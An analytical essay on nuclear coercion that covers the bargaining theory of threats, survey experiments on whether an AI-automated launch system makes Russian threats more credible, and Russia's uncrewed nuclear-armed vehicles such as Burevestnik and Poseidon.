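In 1958 a woman handed a New York bank teller a note saying she had a glass of acid and would throw it at him unless he filled a bag with cash. A glass of clear liquid stood on the ledge in front of him. He gave her $3,420. Casselman, in *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion*, retells the story from a 1959 lecture by Ellsberg, a young economist who later leaked the Pentagon Papers. Casselman puts invented numbers on the damage to the teller.

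| The teller's choice | The woman's response | Damage to the teller |
|---|---|---|
| Hands over the money | Leaves | 20 |
| Refuses | Does nothing | 0 |
| Refuses | Throws the acid | 100 |

Let *p* be the chance, as the target sees it, that the threatener will attack if the target stands firm. Let *C* be the cost of the attack and *V* the value of standing firm, which for the teller is the 20 units he saves by refusing and getting away with it. The target should give in if

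*p* × *C* > *V*

The teller should therefore hand over the money if he thinks the chance of an attack is above 20/100, or one in five. Ellsberg called this threshold the critical risk.

Schelling (1980) reached an equivalent formula in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. He set the value of standing firm at 1 and let *X* stand for how much worse an attack would be than giving in. The threshold is 1/(1 + *X*). For the teller, an attack is 80 units worse than paying, four times the value of standing firm, so *X* is 4 and the threshold is again one in five.

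With nuclear weapons the threshold could be much lower. If the harm from an attack would be 100 times what a country gains by standing firm, the country should give in once it puts the chance of attack above 1%. So a nuclear threat does not need to be very believable to work. But the target may think that a leader who can see the consequences of an attack is less than 1% likely to order one.

### Binding oneself

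In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so only the other driver can prevent a crash. The tactic works only if the other driver sees this and can still swerve.

*The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968) lists four ways to make a costly threat plausible. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably to carrying it out, put up something he will forfeit if he backs down, make the victim unsure what a rational person would do, or seem irrational. An automated launch system is an attempt to bind the threatener irrevocably. Announcing the system publicly also gives him something to forfeit, since a leader loses some face if his announcement proves false.

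Schwartz and Horowitz argue that automation commits a leader to a threat more firmly than older methods do. Governments can give launch authority to junior officers, put missiles on high alert or stake their reputation on a public threat. In each case a person still has to launch the weapons and may refuse. A computer would launch when its sensors detected the forbidden act, unless its designers had programmed it to weigh the consequences. But people would still have to build the system and switch it on, and they might keep a way to override it.

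### Leaving something to chance

Schelling had another solution, which he called "the threat that leaves something to chance". Suppose two people are in a rowing boat and one says, "Row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both." The other will not believe it. If the first person starts rocking the boat so that it might tip over, the other has a reason to row. The first person only has to accept a small risk of drowning, rather than choose to drown.

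Leaders in a crisis can create such a risk by putting forces on alert or fighting a limited war. Either step makes an accident, a false alarm or a misreading more likely, and neither side can fully control what follows. Schelling added that an opponent who gets away with defying such a threat has learned little, just as surviving one round of Russian roulette doesn't show that the game is safe.

His ideal version was a black box containing a roulette wheel. The wheel would spin once a day, with a known chance of starting a total war, until the other side met his demands, and he would have no way to stop it. This suits compellence, where the threatener often has to start inflicting harm or creating risk before the target obeys. The daily risk has to be small because it accumulates. A 1% chance of war each week adds up to about 10% over ten weeks, which a determined government might accept,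 but a 20% weekly chance adds up to 89%.

A country making a deterrent threat can wait for its opponent to act. If Russia occupied Estonia, it could then stop, leave the next move to NATO, and use an automated threat to deter NATO from reversing the conquest. Schwartz and Horowitz note that one could equally call this compellence, because Russia would be demanding that NATO abandon its existing commitment under Article 5 of its treaty to defend any member that is attacked.

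### The doomsday machine

In *Not Look or Be Too Dangerous*, an excerpt from his book *On Thermonuclear War*, the RAND nuclear strategist Herman Kahn (1960) imagined the most extreme way of binding oneself: a computer linked to bombs that could destroy life on Earth. If the Soviet Union attacked the United States, the computer would set them off, and nobody could stop it. Kahn was mocking the view, common at the time, that any nuclear war had to be total and unstoppable.

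According to a Hudson Institute paper, Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, resistant to accidents and controllable. The doomsday machine does very well on the first three. It would also be fairly cheap, because the bombs could stay in the owner's country or in the ocean and would need no missiles. Kahn granted, in a passage quoted on QuoteWise's *Herman Kahn*, that the machine would minimise the chance of accidents and miscalculations. He still rejected it, because a failure "kills too many people and kills them too automatically". He also did not think that replacing the computer with human controllers would make the machine acceptable, since no government would spend billions of dollars to give a few people that much power over the world.

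The 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove* borrowed the doomsday machine and added a different flaw, secrecy. Ellsberg, in a book excerpt published by the Chicago broadcaster WTTW, recalls that the film's Soviet leader installed the machine before telling anyone about it. A rogue American commander then sent bombers to attack, and a single explosion set it off. A secret machine deters nobody, because a threat can only influence people who have heard of it. Perimeter could reassure Soviet leaders that retaliation would follow their deaths even if no American knew the system existed, but a state that wants to coerce an opponent has to announce its machine and be believed.

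An announcement might not have stopped the rogue commander either. Schelling warned that an opponent may have lost control of its allies or commanders, and that it is then prudent to threaten a risk of war rather than certain war.

### Three experiments about Estonia

To test whether automation makes a nuclear threat more believable, Schwartz and Horowitz asked people in Britain about an imaginary crisis. They preregistered the experiments, recording their predictions before collecting the answers. In the scenario, set in 2030, the war in Ukraine ended in 2025, Putin still leads Russia, and Russia has invaded Estonia.

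The researchers used three versions of Putin's threat. In the ambiguous version, he warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia but did not mention nuclear weapons. In the explicit version, he said Russia would launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign of such an attack. The automated version added that an AI system would launch the weapon by itself if Russian sensors detected such an attack. Participants also read that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed Putin's order and, in the automated version, that the system was switched on.

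In September 2023, 800 members of the public took part in Study 1. All read the ambiguous threat first. Then about half read the explicit threat under human control, and the rest read the automated one. They estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's red line, and said whether they would support crossing it.

Stating the nuclear threat openly had a large effect. After the ambiguous threat, 35% thought nuclear use more likely than not if NATO crossed the line. After an explicit threat, whether automated or human-controlled, 56% did, and support for crossing the line fell from 54% to 45%. Automation added to the effect. On average, people who read the automated threat put the chance of nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher than people who read the human-controlled one. The share strongly opposed to crossing the line was 20% with automation and 10.9%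 without.

Automation had less effect on support for crossing the line, which stayed between 42% and 47% in the two groups. Some of the increase in strong opposition therefore probably came from people who would otherwise have opposed crossing the line less firmly. Schwartz and Horowitz had also expected the automated threat to make people more afraid of Russia, more supportive of military spending and less willing to give up British nuclear weapons. None of these effects appeared, perhaps because any explicit nuclear threat already produced most of the change in these attitudes.

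Study 2, run in February 2024 with about 1,060 members of the public, used gentler wording. The automated version no longer said, as it had in Study 1, that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision, because a real system might well have an override. The researchers also removed the matching sentence about Putin's final decision from the other version. The automated threat was still more believable, but the difference in willingness to cross the line was no longer statistically significant.

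In October 2024, 117 members of parliament read threats with the same wording. Because the group was small, each MP read both explicit threats in random order. MPs were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated. If automation made no difference, chance would produce a result like this about one time in fifty. But the MPs did not find the automated threat more believable. They put the chance of nuclear use at 38.5% with Putin in control and 39.1% with the machine in control.

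| | Study 1: 800 members of the public | Study 2: about 1,060 members of the public | Study 3: 117 MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final decision explicitly left to a computer | Yes | No | No |
| Automated threat more believable | Yes, by 12.3 points | Yes | No |
| Automated threat made people less willing to cross the line | Yes | No significant effect | Yes, by about nine points |
| Mistaken launch seemed more likely | Yes, by over 13 points | Yes | No significant effect |

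Only Study 1, which used the strongest wording, supports both parts of the argument, that automation makes the threat more believable and that people become less willing to defy it.

### What the MPs' answers mean

Nine percentage points of 117 MPs is ten or eleven people. The average answer moved by only 0.18 points on the full seven-point scale from strong support to strong opposition. Switching from the ambiguous threat to the explicit human-controlled one moved the average by 0.39 points, about twice as much. The researchers tested three outcomes and only one changed, so a sceptic could fairly treat the MP result as borderline.

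In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (August 2026), Schwartz and Horowitz told policymakers that MPs were nine points more likely to "support backing down". The experiment measured whether MPs supported crossing the line, which is slightly different, because an MP who moved from mild support to no opinion would also count as no longer supporting it.

If the effect is real, it needs an explanation, because the MPs thought nuclear use about equally likely under both threats. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs were less sure of their estimate for the machine, which was unfamiliar and could not bargain. Under the rule for giving in, this should make no difference, because a firm estimate of 39% and a shaky one give the same expected loss. But people often do not follow the rule. Ellsberg showed that people tend to prefer a gamble with known odds to one with unknown odds, even when their best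 guess of the chance is the same. An MP with that preference might give in to the automated threat but resist Putin's, even though the estimated risk is the same.

MPs might also find it easier to explain a retreat to voters if they could blame a new kind of machine. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The answers about accidents make the results more puzzling. Members of the public in Study 1 thought a mistaken launch was over 13 points more likely under automation, even if NATO did not cross the line. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that this fear could help Russia by encouraging people to back down. But backing down does not protect anyone from a mistaken launch if the machine stays on. The target should care about how much crossing the line raises the chance of an attack. Automation raised the estimated chance of an attack by about the same amount whether NATO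 crossed the line or not, so it gave the public little additional reason to obey.

The MPs' estimates follow the same pattern. With Putin in control, they put the chance of a mistaken launch at 26.3% if NATO held back, about 12 percentage points lower than if it crossed the line. With the automated system in control, the gap was about 11 points. Giving way would make more sense if the MPs assumed that Russia would then switch the system off, but this was not part of the scenario.

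### From a survey to a crisis

Schwartz and Horowitz argue that the experiments were neither too hard nor too easy a test. Russian threats could seem less believable because Britain has its own nuclear weapons and a treaty duty to defend Estonia, and because Russia had made nuclear threats over Ukraine without carrying them out. But Russia had also accepted enormous losses in Ukraine and had previously built a semi-automated launch system, which could make its threats more believable.

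People answering a survey cannot consult allies or military advisers or negotiate with Moscow, and nobody dies if their answer is wrong. Public opinion still matters, because an experiment found that members of Israel's parliament were more willing to use force when the public was in favour. But most MPs would not make the decision themselves, and a British prime minister would have to consider what the United States and the rest of NATO were doing.

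### Whether an opponent would believe in the machine

In the scenario, intelligence agencies had confirmed that the machine existed, so participants did not have to judge this for themselves. A real government would have to, which is probably the largest difference between the experiments and a real crisis. If half of the people in Study 1 had dismissed Putin's announcement and treated the threat as an ordinary one, the 12.3-point effect would have fallen to about six points.

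Because building an automated launch system is dangerous, a state is much safer merely claiming to have one. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that if automation helps a state get its way, other states will be tempted to bluff. Every known bluff gives opponents a reason to doubt the next claim, so a government with a real system would then have trouble showing that it wasn't bluffing.

A government could not easily prove its claim about an automated system by publishing the source code, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. Schelling had already described this problem. To prove that it would fight for a disputed area, a country might have to station troops there in advance, and the enemy would then know where they were. Even if the government published the code, it could not easily prove that the real system ran that code or that no other program could stop it.

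A leader may also be tempted to keep a secret override, since a machine that everyone believes to be unstoppable provides the same leverage whether or not its owner can stop it. The opponent knows this too, and may therefore doubt that the machine is unstoppable.

A target does not need to be certain that the machine is real, however. Suppose that British ministers think a working machine would launch 90% of the time if NATO attacked, and that Putin would launch only 2% of the time if it were a bluff. If defending Estonia is important enough to them that their critical risk is 20%, they should give in once they think there is about a one in five chance that the machine is real:

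0.205 × 90% + 0.795 × 2% ≈ 20%

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Schwartz and Horowitz think a plausible claim could be enough, as it was for the bank teller, who did not test the liquid in the glass.

Schwartz and Horowitz expect governments to take a leader's claim to have automated nuclear launch more seriously if he is losing a war, or rules an autocracy and distrusts the army. A public test or intercepted messages might add to the evidence. But a leader desperate enough to switch on such a machine may also be desperate enough to launch the weapons himself. His threat would then be fairly believable without automation, so the machine would add less to it.

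### What the threatener risks

Schelling observed that people who make a threat have to act on it when it fails, unlike those who make a promise, who have to act when it succeeds. If the target obeys, the threatener does not have to attack. But a machine can launch by mistake, so an automated threat can fail even when the target would have obeyed.

Schelling's algebra shows how much confidence a threatener needs. Set the threatener's gain if the target gives in at 1, let *Y* be its loss in a nuclear war and let *P* be the chance that the target does not give in. If the machine is certain to launch when the target refuses, the threat is worth making only if

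(1 − *P*) − *P* × *Y* > 0

If the threatener would lose 99 times as much in a war as it hopes to gain, it must be more than 99% sure that the target will give in. Yet at least 42% of the public in Study 1 still supported crossing the line after an explicit threat. Governments can resist public opinion, but a leader who knew these results would have little reason to be that sure of success.

A threat can fail for reasons other than defiance. The target may not receive it, or may already have committed itself. Britain leads the NATO force stationed in Estonia, and British soldiers there might be fighting before Putin made any announcement. Schelling described American troops in Cold War Europe as a trip wire, meant to convince Moscow that the United States could not stay out of a European war. The troops in Estonia serve much the same purpose, so both sides might already be committed before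 any threat was made.

By the same algebra, a machine that launches with a small probability is better for the threatener than one that always launches. Suppose the machine had a 2% chance of launching if the target refused. That would still be above the 1% critical risk for a target that stood to lose 100 times what it gained by standing firm. But the threatener's expected loss from a refusal would be about 2 instead of 99, so it would need to be only about two-thirds sure of success. The machine in the Estonia scenario was the more dangerous kind, which launches whenever its sensors report an attack. Probably few governments would trust a rival's claim about its machine's launch probability, so the safer version might be harder to use.

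False alarms affect the calculation in a similar way. Even if the target obeys, a machine that always launches is worth switching on only if the chance of a false alarm during the crisis is below 1%. That standard would be hard to meet in the Estonia scenario, where the machine's sensors would have to recognise a conventional missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft during an invasion, with Russian and NATO forces both active nearby. Missile warning centres have raised serious false alarms even though they look for large nuclear attacks, which are much easier to distinguish from ordinary military activity.

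Schelling saw one safety advantage in automation. An opponent that knows the machine is automatic has less reason to hold out in the hope that the threatener will lose his nerve, so the dangerous period may be shorter. An opponent that suspects someone can override the machine has a reason to wait and see whether they do, so the advantage disappears.

### The record of nuclear coercion

There is no historical test of an automated threat used in this way, but there is evidence about ordinary nuclear threats. In a 2017 book, the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann used statistics and case studies and found little evidence that nuclear weapons are useful for more than self-defence. Schwartz and Horowitz quote them as saying that nuclear threats for offensive purposes "fundamentally lack credibility".

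One of the sceptics' main examples resembles the Estonia scenario. In 1999 Pakistan moved troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, apparently hoping that its nuclear weapons would make India accept the new situation. India fought back, and the sceptics count the resulting Kargil War as a failed attempt at nuclear blackmail.

Matthew Kroenig, another political scientist, argued in 2018 that a state with a larger or better nuclear arsenal than its opponent has more bargaining power, because it expects to suffer less in a nuclear war and can therefore accept more risk in a crisis. David Logan has disputed this. If Kroenig is right, Russia's much larger arsenal should already give it some leverage over Britain alone, though the United States is committed to defending its NATO allies. Automation would then appeal more to a weaker state that had no other way to win a contest of risk-taking.

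Sechser and Fuhrmann's finding does not rule out automated threats, because they blame past failures on low credibility, which automation is meant to fix. The case for automation therefore depends on whether low credibility was the main reason that nuclear threats failed. Study 1 gives some evidence that it was not the only one. After an explicit threat, most people thought Russia probably would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, but 45% still supported crossing it. If so many people support defying a threat that most believe, making it more believable will help only up to a point.

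American officials have also taken ordinary Russian threats seriously. Schwartz and Horowitz cite reports that US intelligence at one point put the chance of Russian nuclear use as high as 50% if Russia's lines in southern Ukraine collapsed. Russia did not need an automated system to make that possibility credible. But the estimate concerned a desperate response to a military collapse, so it does not show that a Russian leader could use a similar threat to keep newly conquered land.

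### How a target could respond

Schwartz and Horowitz want governments to prepare for automated threats. They suggest announcing sanctions against any state caught building such a system, agreeing on a ban, and running NATO war games to work out a response. They also want nuclear powers to strengthen their second-strike forces. Stronger forces would make automated retaliation less tempting, but they would do less against an aggressor that automated its threats to keep a conquest. In the scenario Schwartz and Horowitz used, Britain could retaliate with nuclear weapons, and the automated threat still seemed to make some MPs more cautious.

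A target could also commit itself before receiving a threat. NATO could state that it would ignore any claim about an automated launch system, or put more troops in Estonia. If Russia believed NATO was committed, it would have less to gain from building such a system or pretending to have one. But if Russia had already switched on a real system with no override, the same commitment would make it harder for NATO to avoid a nuclear attack.

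## Uncrewed vehicles as carriers of weapons of mass destruction

A nuclear threat also depends on the weapon surviving until the order comes and then reaching its target. Uncrewed vehicles might be better at both, because they can stay out longer and take routes too slow or dangerous for people. Russia has gone furthest in developing such vehicles. It is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, and Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and announced tests of both in the last week of October 2025.

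### How a patrol differs from a missile flight

Nuclear missiles have flown without crews since the 1950s. A ballistic missile burns its engines for a few minutes and then coasts along an arc to a target that people chose before launch. Hruby and Miller therefore do not count it as autonomous, although it steers itself and nobody can contact it in flight. They define a fully autonomous nuclear weapon as one that could change course, avoid obstacles or interceptors, identify a target, wait, or return home without human help, and they found none in service in 2021.

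In *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green distinguish launch platforms from delivery vehicles. A launch platform, such as a bomber or submarine, carries a weapon to its launch point and normally returns, while a delivery vehicle, such as a missile or torpedo, carries the warhead to the target and does not return. People have always been in charge of launch platforms, so an uncrewed nuclear bomber would be a bigger break with the past than a new kind of missile.

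An uncrewed vehicle differs from a ballistic missile mainly in when somebody has to decide to attack. Launching a missile is itself that decision, but a vehicle on patrol leaves its base with a warhead before anyone has decided to use it, so the order has to reach it later, or its software has to act without one. Horowitz and his co-authors conclude that a government sending out such a vehicle would in effect delegate the decision to start a nuclear war to some combination of a radio link and a computer. That seems too strong as long as the link works, because a person still decides, but it is about right if the link fails.

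Drones also make it harder for opponents to tell whether an attack has begun. When a ballistic missile leaves its silo, they know a weapon is on its way, but a drone that leaves its base with a warhead may only be going on patrol.

| Carrier | Can wait with its warhead before an attack order | Can its owner call it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missile | No, except in its silo, truck or submarine | No |
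| Crewed bomber | Yes | Yes, and the crew can also turn back unasked |
| Uncrewed bomber | Yes | Only while its radio link or its return program works |
| Burevestnik | Possibly | Unknown |
| Poseidon | Possibly | Unknown, and radio works badly under water |

### What a state gains without a crew

The clearest advantage of uncrewed aircraft is endurance. The crews of the American B-2 bomber have flown missions of up to 40 hours, according to *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, while uncrewed aircraft had already stayed up for 80 hours by 2019. An uncrewed aircraft that could refuel in the air might fly for several days, until it ran short of engine lubricant or something broke. Crews can last much longer than 40 hours, though. Two men set the record for a flight with refuelling in the air, 64 days, in a Cessna light aircraft that took off in 1958. But few governments would want pilots to carry nuclear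 weapons for that long.

A bomber already in the air survives a missile strike on its airfield. A government with several such aircraft on patrol would have less reason to fear a disarming first strike, and so less reason to launch on warning. As with a dead hand, the gain is greatest for a country with a few vulnerable bases and no missile submarines. Horowitz and his co-authors expect that some weaker nuclear states might also see drones as a cheaper, longer-range substitute for bombers, but cheap drones are easier to shoot down.

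Uncrewed vehicles may also be better at getting past defences. They can fly close to the ground or follow deep undersea routes, and they do not have to return. Hruby and Miller think this could increase a state's confidence in its second strike and make missile defence more expensive for its opponent. They add that weapons able to locate their targets precisely could let a state use smaller or fewer warheads.

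Some leaders might value an uncrewed vehicle because nobody aboard could refuse an order. The advantage is limited, since ballistic missiles have no crew either. The officers who launch a missile could still refuse, and so could a drone's operators on the ground. A government could rule out refusal only by automating the decision to attack, which would make the vehicle similar to a "dead hand" system, which launches nuclear weapons automatically.

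### What it loses

Military officers use the term "nuclear surety" for firm human control over nuclear weapons. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green argue that surety is weaker when nobody on board has physical custody of the warhead. In 2011 an American RQ-170 stealth drone came down in Iran, and the Iranian government obtained sensitive technology. If the drone had been carrying a nuclear warhead, Iran would have obtained a nuclear weapon.

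Long endurance makes such losses more likely because something can go wrong in every extra hour of flight. Suppose a state keeps four nuclear-armed drones in the air at all times and loses two for every 100,000 hours flown. The four drones would fly about 35,000 hours a year, so the state would lose one roughly every 17 months. If the loss rate were ten times lower, it would still lose one about every 14 years.

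Crewed aircraft carrying nuclear weapons have also crashed. American bombers with hydrogen bombs aboard crashed in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968, while flying the standing patrols that the United States then kept up to guard against a surprise attack. None of the bombs produced a nuclear explosion, but plutonium contaminated the ground in Spain and the ice in Greenland, and the United States ended the patrols in 1968. Much of the risk therefore comes from flying nuclear weapons in peacetime, with or without a crew, and a government with drones would be tempted to start doing so again.

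Hacking is a danger more specific to uncrewed vehicles, because a drone has no crew to switch off a misbehaving computer or cut it out of the controls by hand. Removing the radio link would close one way in, but the owner could then no longer recall the vehicle, and malware might still get in through the software that ground staff use for maintenance. Horowitz and his co-authors consider a takeover by a third party the worst case, though not a likely one, because the third party could use one country's nuclear drone to attack another and so start a war between them. A less sophisticated attacker could jam satellite-navigation signals, which is cheap, or send false ones, which Hruby and Miller say are known to divert drones.

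The designers also have to decide what the vehicle does if it loses radio contact. If it flies home, an enemy can end the patrol by jamming the radio. If it keeps circling, it will eventually run out of fuel or break down with a warhead aboard. If it attacks, a broken antenna could start a war. This is the always/never dilemma, and better software does not remove it, because silence alone does not show whether the government has been destroyed. A bomber crew could not tell from silence either, but it could listen to civilian broadcasts, call another aircraft or see whether a city was still standing.

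### Burevestnik

In March 2018, Vladimir Putin announced Burevestnik, which he described as a cruise missile with a small nuclear reactor for an engine, almost unlimited range and an unpredictable path at low altitude. Burevestnik could in principle take long detours, whereas the fuel that ordinary cruise missiles carry limits them to fairly direct routes. In *The 9M730 Burevestnik Nears Readiness*, walberque points out that the missile could fly low enough to avoid some radars and reach the United States from directions that missile defences do not cover.

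Russia had tested Burevestnik at least thirteen times by 2019, and Western analysts and American intelligence counted only two of the tests as partly successful, according to *Russia is likely preparing new test of ’Burevestnik’ cruise missile*, a report on the Ukrainian site Censor.net. In August 2019 an explosion at a navy range on the White Sea killed five nuclear engineers and two servicemen and briefly raised radiation levels. Russian officials never identified the weapon, according to Castanet's *Russia has tested a new nuclear-capable missile, Putin and top general say*, but the United States said it was Burevestnik.

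On 26 October 2025 General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the General Staff, told Putin that the missile had flown 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours on 21 October. He added that this was not the limit of its range and that its manoeuvres had shown it could evade air and missile defences, according to *Russia gradually develops nuclear forces*, a report by the Russian state news agency TASS.

If the figures are right, they are good evidence that the engine can run for most of a day, which many Western experts had doubted. They are much weaker evidence that the missile can evade defences, because nobody was trying to shoot it down when it turned and climbed. The figures also imply an average speed of about 930 kilometres an hour, roughly that of an airliner. At that speed the missile would take more than eight hours to reach a target 8,000 kilometres away, and fighters would have time to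 intercept it if radar or a satellite found it on the way.

Russian officials declared testing of the Burevestnik cruise missile complete in October 2025, but in May 2026 Putin said that work on it was still "in the final stage". That August, both of Russia's Il-976 aircraft, which track missiles in flight and record test data, arrived at an airfield on Novaya Zemlya in the Arctic. A Norwegian analyst quoted in The Insider's *Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile* (2026) said this might mean another test. The aircraft's arrival does not prove that a missile flew, but if the Burevestnik needs more testing, it is probably not yet ready for service.

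Putin often calls both of Russia's nuclear-powered weapons unique, as Starchak (2026) notes for the Carnegie Endowment. Pavel Podvig, who runs an independent research project on Russian nuclear forces, told The Moscow Times (2025) that nobody else has built a nuclear-powered missile mainly because "it's not a very effective weapon". The United States and the Soviet Union both worked on such missiles during the Cold War but abandoned them as too hazardous.

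Like O'Brien, Podvig sees Burevestnik as an answer to American missile defence, but he thinks the answer is political. He told The Moscow Times that the missile lets the president say Russia has weapons which such defences cannot stop. According to Kristensen (2026) and his colleagues at the Federation of American Scientists, Russian leaders have long considered American missile defence a real future risk to their ability to retaliate. But the United States has only a few dozen interceptors built to stop intercontinental missiles, while Russia deploys well over a thousand strategic warheads. Russia can already get through these defences with its existing missiles, and will still be able to unless the defences become far larger.

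Burevestnik may need very little new autonomy. Podvig calls it "very similar to other cruise missiles" apart from its engine, and cruise missiles have followed preplanned routes over mapped terrain for decades. A flight of 14,000 kilometres needs a longer plan of the same kind. The missile would need much more autonomy if Russia wanted it to wait in the air for days or change its route by itself, as Hruby and Miller thought the announcement suggested. They found no public detail on how it would do this. The software would also have to make the missile fail safely, and it is hard to say what a safe failure would be when the missile carries both a reactor and a warhead.

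### Poseidon

Poseidon is a torpedo large enough to contain a nuclear reactor. According to *V Belem morju izplula »podmornica sodnega dne«, nosi lahko več jedrskih konic*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Slovenske novice, Russian media credit it with a range of more than 10,000 kilometres and a diving depth of 1,000 metres. In the 1950s, Soviet designers considered a nuclear torpedo for attacking coasts, but they could not fit a reactor into it, and without one it would have travelled only 30 kilometres. Putin says Poseidon is meant for use against aircraft carrier groups and coastal targets, and that it relies on speed, depth, manoeuvrability and quietness.

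There is little public evidence of what Poseidon can do. Arms Control Association's *Russia Tests Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile, Torpedo* (2025) records that Russia announced a successful test on 29 October 2025, three days after the Burevestnik announcement. In August 2026 the Khabarovsk, a submarine designed to carry Poseidon, began its first sea trials in the White Sea, according to Nilsen (2026), in *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time*. The submarine can reportedly carry up to six of the torpedoes, and Russia plans thirty torpedoes and four submarines. The sea trials show that the programme is advancing, but not how difficult the torpedo is to detect.

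Objects moving fast under water are noisy, and analysts disagree about whether NATO sonar, perhaps aided by submarine-hunting drones, would detect Poseidon. At its reported top speed of 70 knots, it would take about 57 hours to reach New York from the Barents Sea, by the calculation in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, and about 41 hours from the strait between Greenland and Iceland. If it had to slow to 10 knots to avoid detection, the trip from the Barents Sea would take nearly 17 days.

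A slow weapon can still deter, because an attacker who knows that New York will be destroyed two days later has much the same reason not to attack as if the destruction were immediate. But the delay could make a war harder to end. Two governments might agree on a ceasefire within hours of the first explosions while a torpedo that nobody could contact was still on its way. Launching from closer would help only partly, since a Poseidon launched near Bermuda would still take over ten hours to reach New York.

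A working recall system would solve this problem, but radio travels badly through sea water, so a torpedo at depth might not receive the signal. An enemy might also interfere through the recall channel. Cox and Williams suggested banning or limiting fully autonomous nuclear weapons that nobody can recall or redirect in a crisis. Hruby and Miller preferred their own broader ban, partly because they thought it would be easier to verify. A ballistic missile cannot be recalled either, but its flight lasts half an hour, which leaves little time to change course. The case for requiring recall is stronger for weapons that travel longer. Such a rule would need a new agreement, since New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Russia’s Nuclear Weapons*, 2026).

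Poseidon also adds less to Russian deterrence than its size suggests because, as O'Brien noted, it cannot reach targets inland. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green acknowledged that it would matter more against a country with most of its important targets near the sea. A huge warhead is of little use for a limited strike meant to persuade an enemy to stop fighting, because the victim would probably retaliate in kind. Horowitz and his colleagues thought an attack on ships was more plausible, and that confidence in such an attack might make Russian leaders more willing to risk one.

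Reports differ on how autonomous Poseidon needs to be. One Russian article suggested that it could use AI to evade pursuing ships. The naval analyst H. I. Sutton disputed this and expected it to follow simple, fairly direct routes for the sake of reliability. Hruby and Miller reached a similar view from the size of the warhead. A weapon that destroys a harbour does not need to find a particular pier, so its makers can set the detonation point before launch. They judged it probably semi-autonomous, though they could not tell whether it would detect and steer around obstacles.

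As long as Poseidon stays in a submarine, a crew receives the launch order and can question it. Reports have also described a launcher that would sit on the seabed, which would be more worrying if it had no crew. An order would then have to reach it through the water after an attack, and the obvious alternative would be an automatic trigger like the one Marshal Akhromeev is said to have rejected for Perimeter. No public evidence shows that Russia has built such a system.

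Richard Connolly, a specialist on Russian defence, told reporters that Poseidon is a doomsday weapon that Russia will not have in large numbers. He sees little sense in spending billions on defences against it, because Russia would use it only when a general nuclear war had already begun.

### The American argument over crewed bombers

The United States is building a new bomber, the B-21 Raider, that will be able to carry nuclear weapons and, reportedly, fly without a crew. The Air Force has shown no wish to fly it uncrewed with nuclear weapons aboard. In a report on the future of remotely piloted aircraft, it wrote that nuclear strike "may not be technically feasible unless safeguards are developed", and that even then it might not consider drones for the mission. In 2016 General Robin Rand, who commanded the Air Force's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, said he was planning on a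 crewed B-21. "I like the man in the loop ... very much," he said, particularly for the nuclear mission.

Hruby and Miller described the policy in 2021 as optional autonomy for conventional missions and human control for every nuclear one. The Biden administration made a similar promise the following year, to keep a human in the loop. But "human control" is a weaker requirement than Rand's. An officer flying a nuclear-armed B-21 by satellite from Nevada would control it, and an officer who had to approve the release of its weapons would be in the loop, though neither would be aboard. A future administration could therefore remove the crew without breaking the promise as worded.

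Whether that would be a mistake depends on what a crew contributes. A crew can notice a fault in the weapon or the navigation system, keep control of the bomb if the radio fails, and turn back if something is plainly wrong. It cannot judge whether the president's order was wise, because it sees less of the war than the president does. A crew is most useful when satellites have been destroyed and enemies are jamming every frequency, which is also when a remotely flown bomber would be least dependable. The United States would gain little by removing the crew, because its submarines already provide the endurance that an uncrewed bomber would offer.

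Other countries may judge such vehicles differently. A Russian air force general said in 2012 that his country could field an uncrewed nuclear bomber in the 2040s. Hruby and Miller expect fully autonomous nuclear weapons to become more attractive if air and space defences improve greatly, or if arsenals shrink and each remaining weapon matters more. Deep cuts could therefore increase the appeal of the carriers that supporters of disarmament would least like to see.

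### Drone swarms as weapons of mass destruction

In *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (2020), the American researcher Zachary Kallenborn argued that some drone swarms are weapons of mass destruction even when they carry only conventional explosives. His claim covers only what he called armed fully autonomous drone swarms, whose drones coordinate with one another and choose and attack targets without a person's approval. He reasoned that these swarms, like nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, could cause mass harm and are too loosely controlled to keep them from harming civilians.

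Official definitions of weapons of mass destruction mostly exclude uncrewed vehicles. In 1948 a United Nations commission defined such weapons as atomic, radioactive, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, along with any future weapon of comparable destructive effect. An uncrewed vehicle could qualify under that last clause only if it were as destructive as the listed weapons. The Pentagon's definition covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons but excludes a separate vehicle that only transports them. American criminal law is much broader and includes ordinary bombs and grenades, which is why prosecutors could charge the surviving Boston Marathon bomber with using a weapon of mass destruction. A single drone carrying a grenade would qualify under that law, which makes its definition too broad to be useful in thinking about war.

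Kallenborn needs both of his criteria, scale and lack of control, because either one alone would include conventional weapons. Scale alone would include the firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945, when crewed aircraft killed around 100,000 people with conventional bombs. Landmines would qualify if lack of control were enough, since they explode whether a soldier or a child sets them off, yet governments regulate them as conventional weapons.

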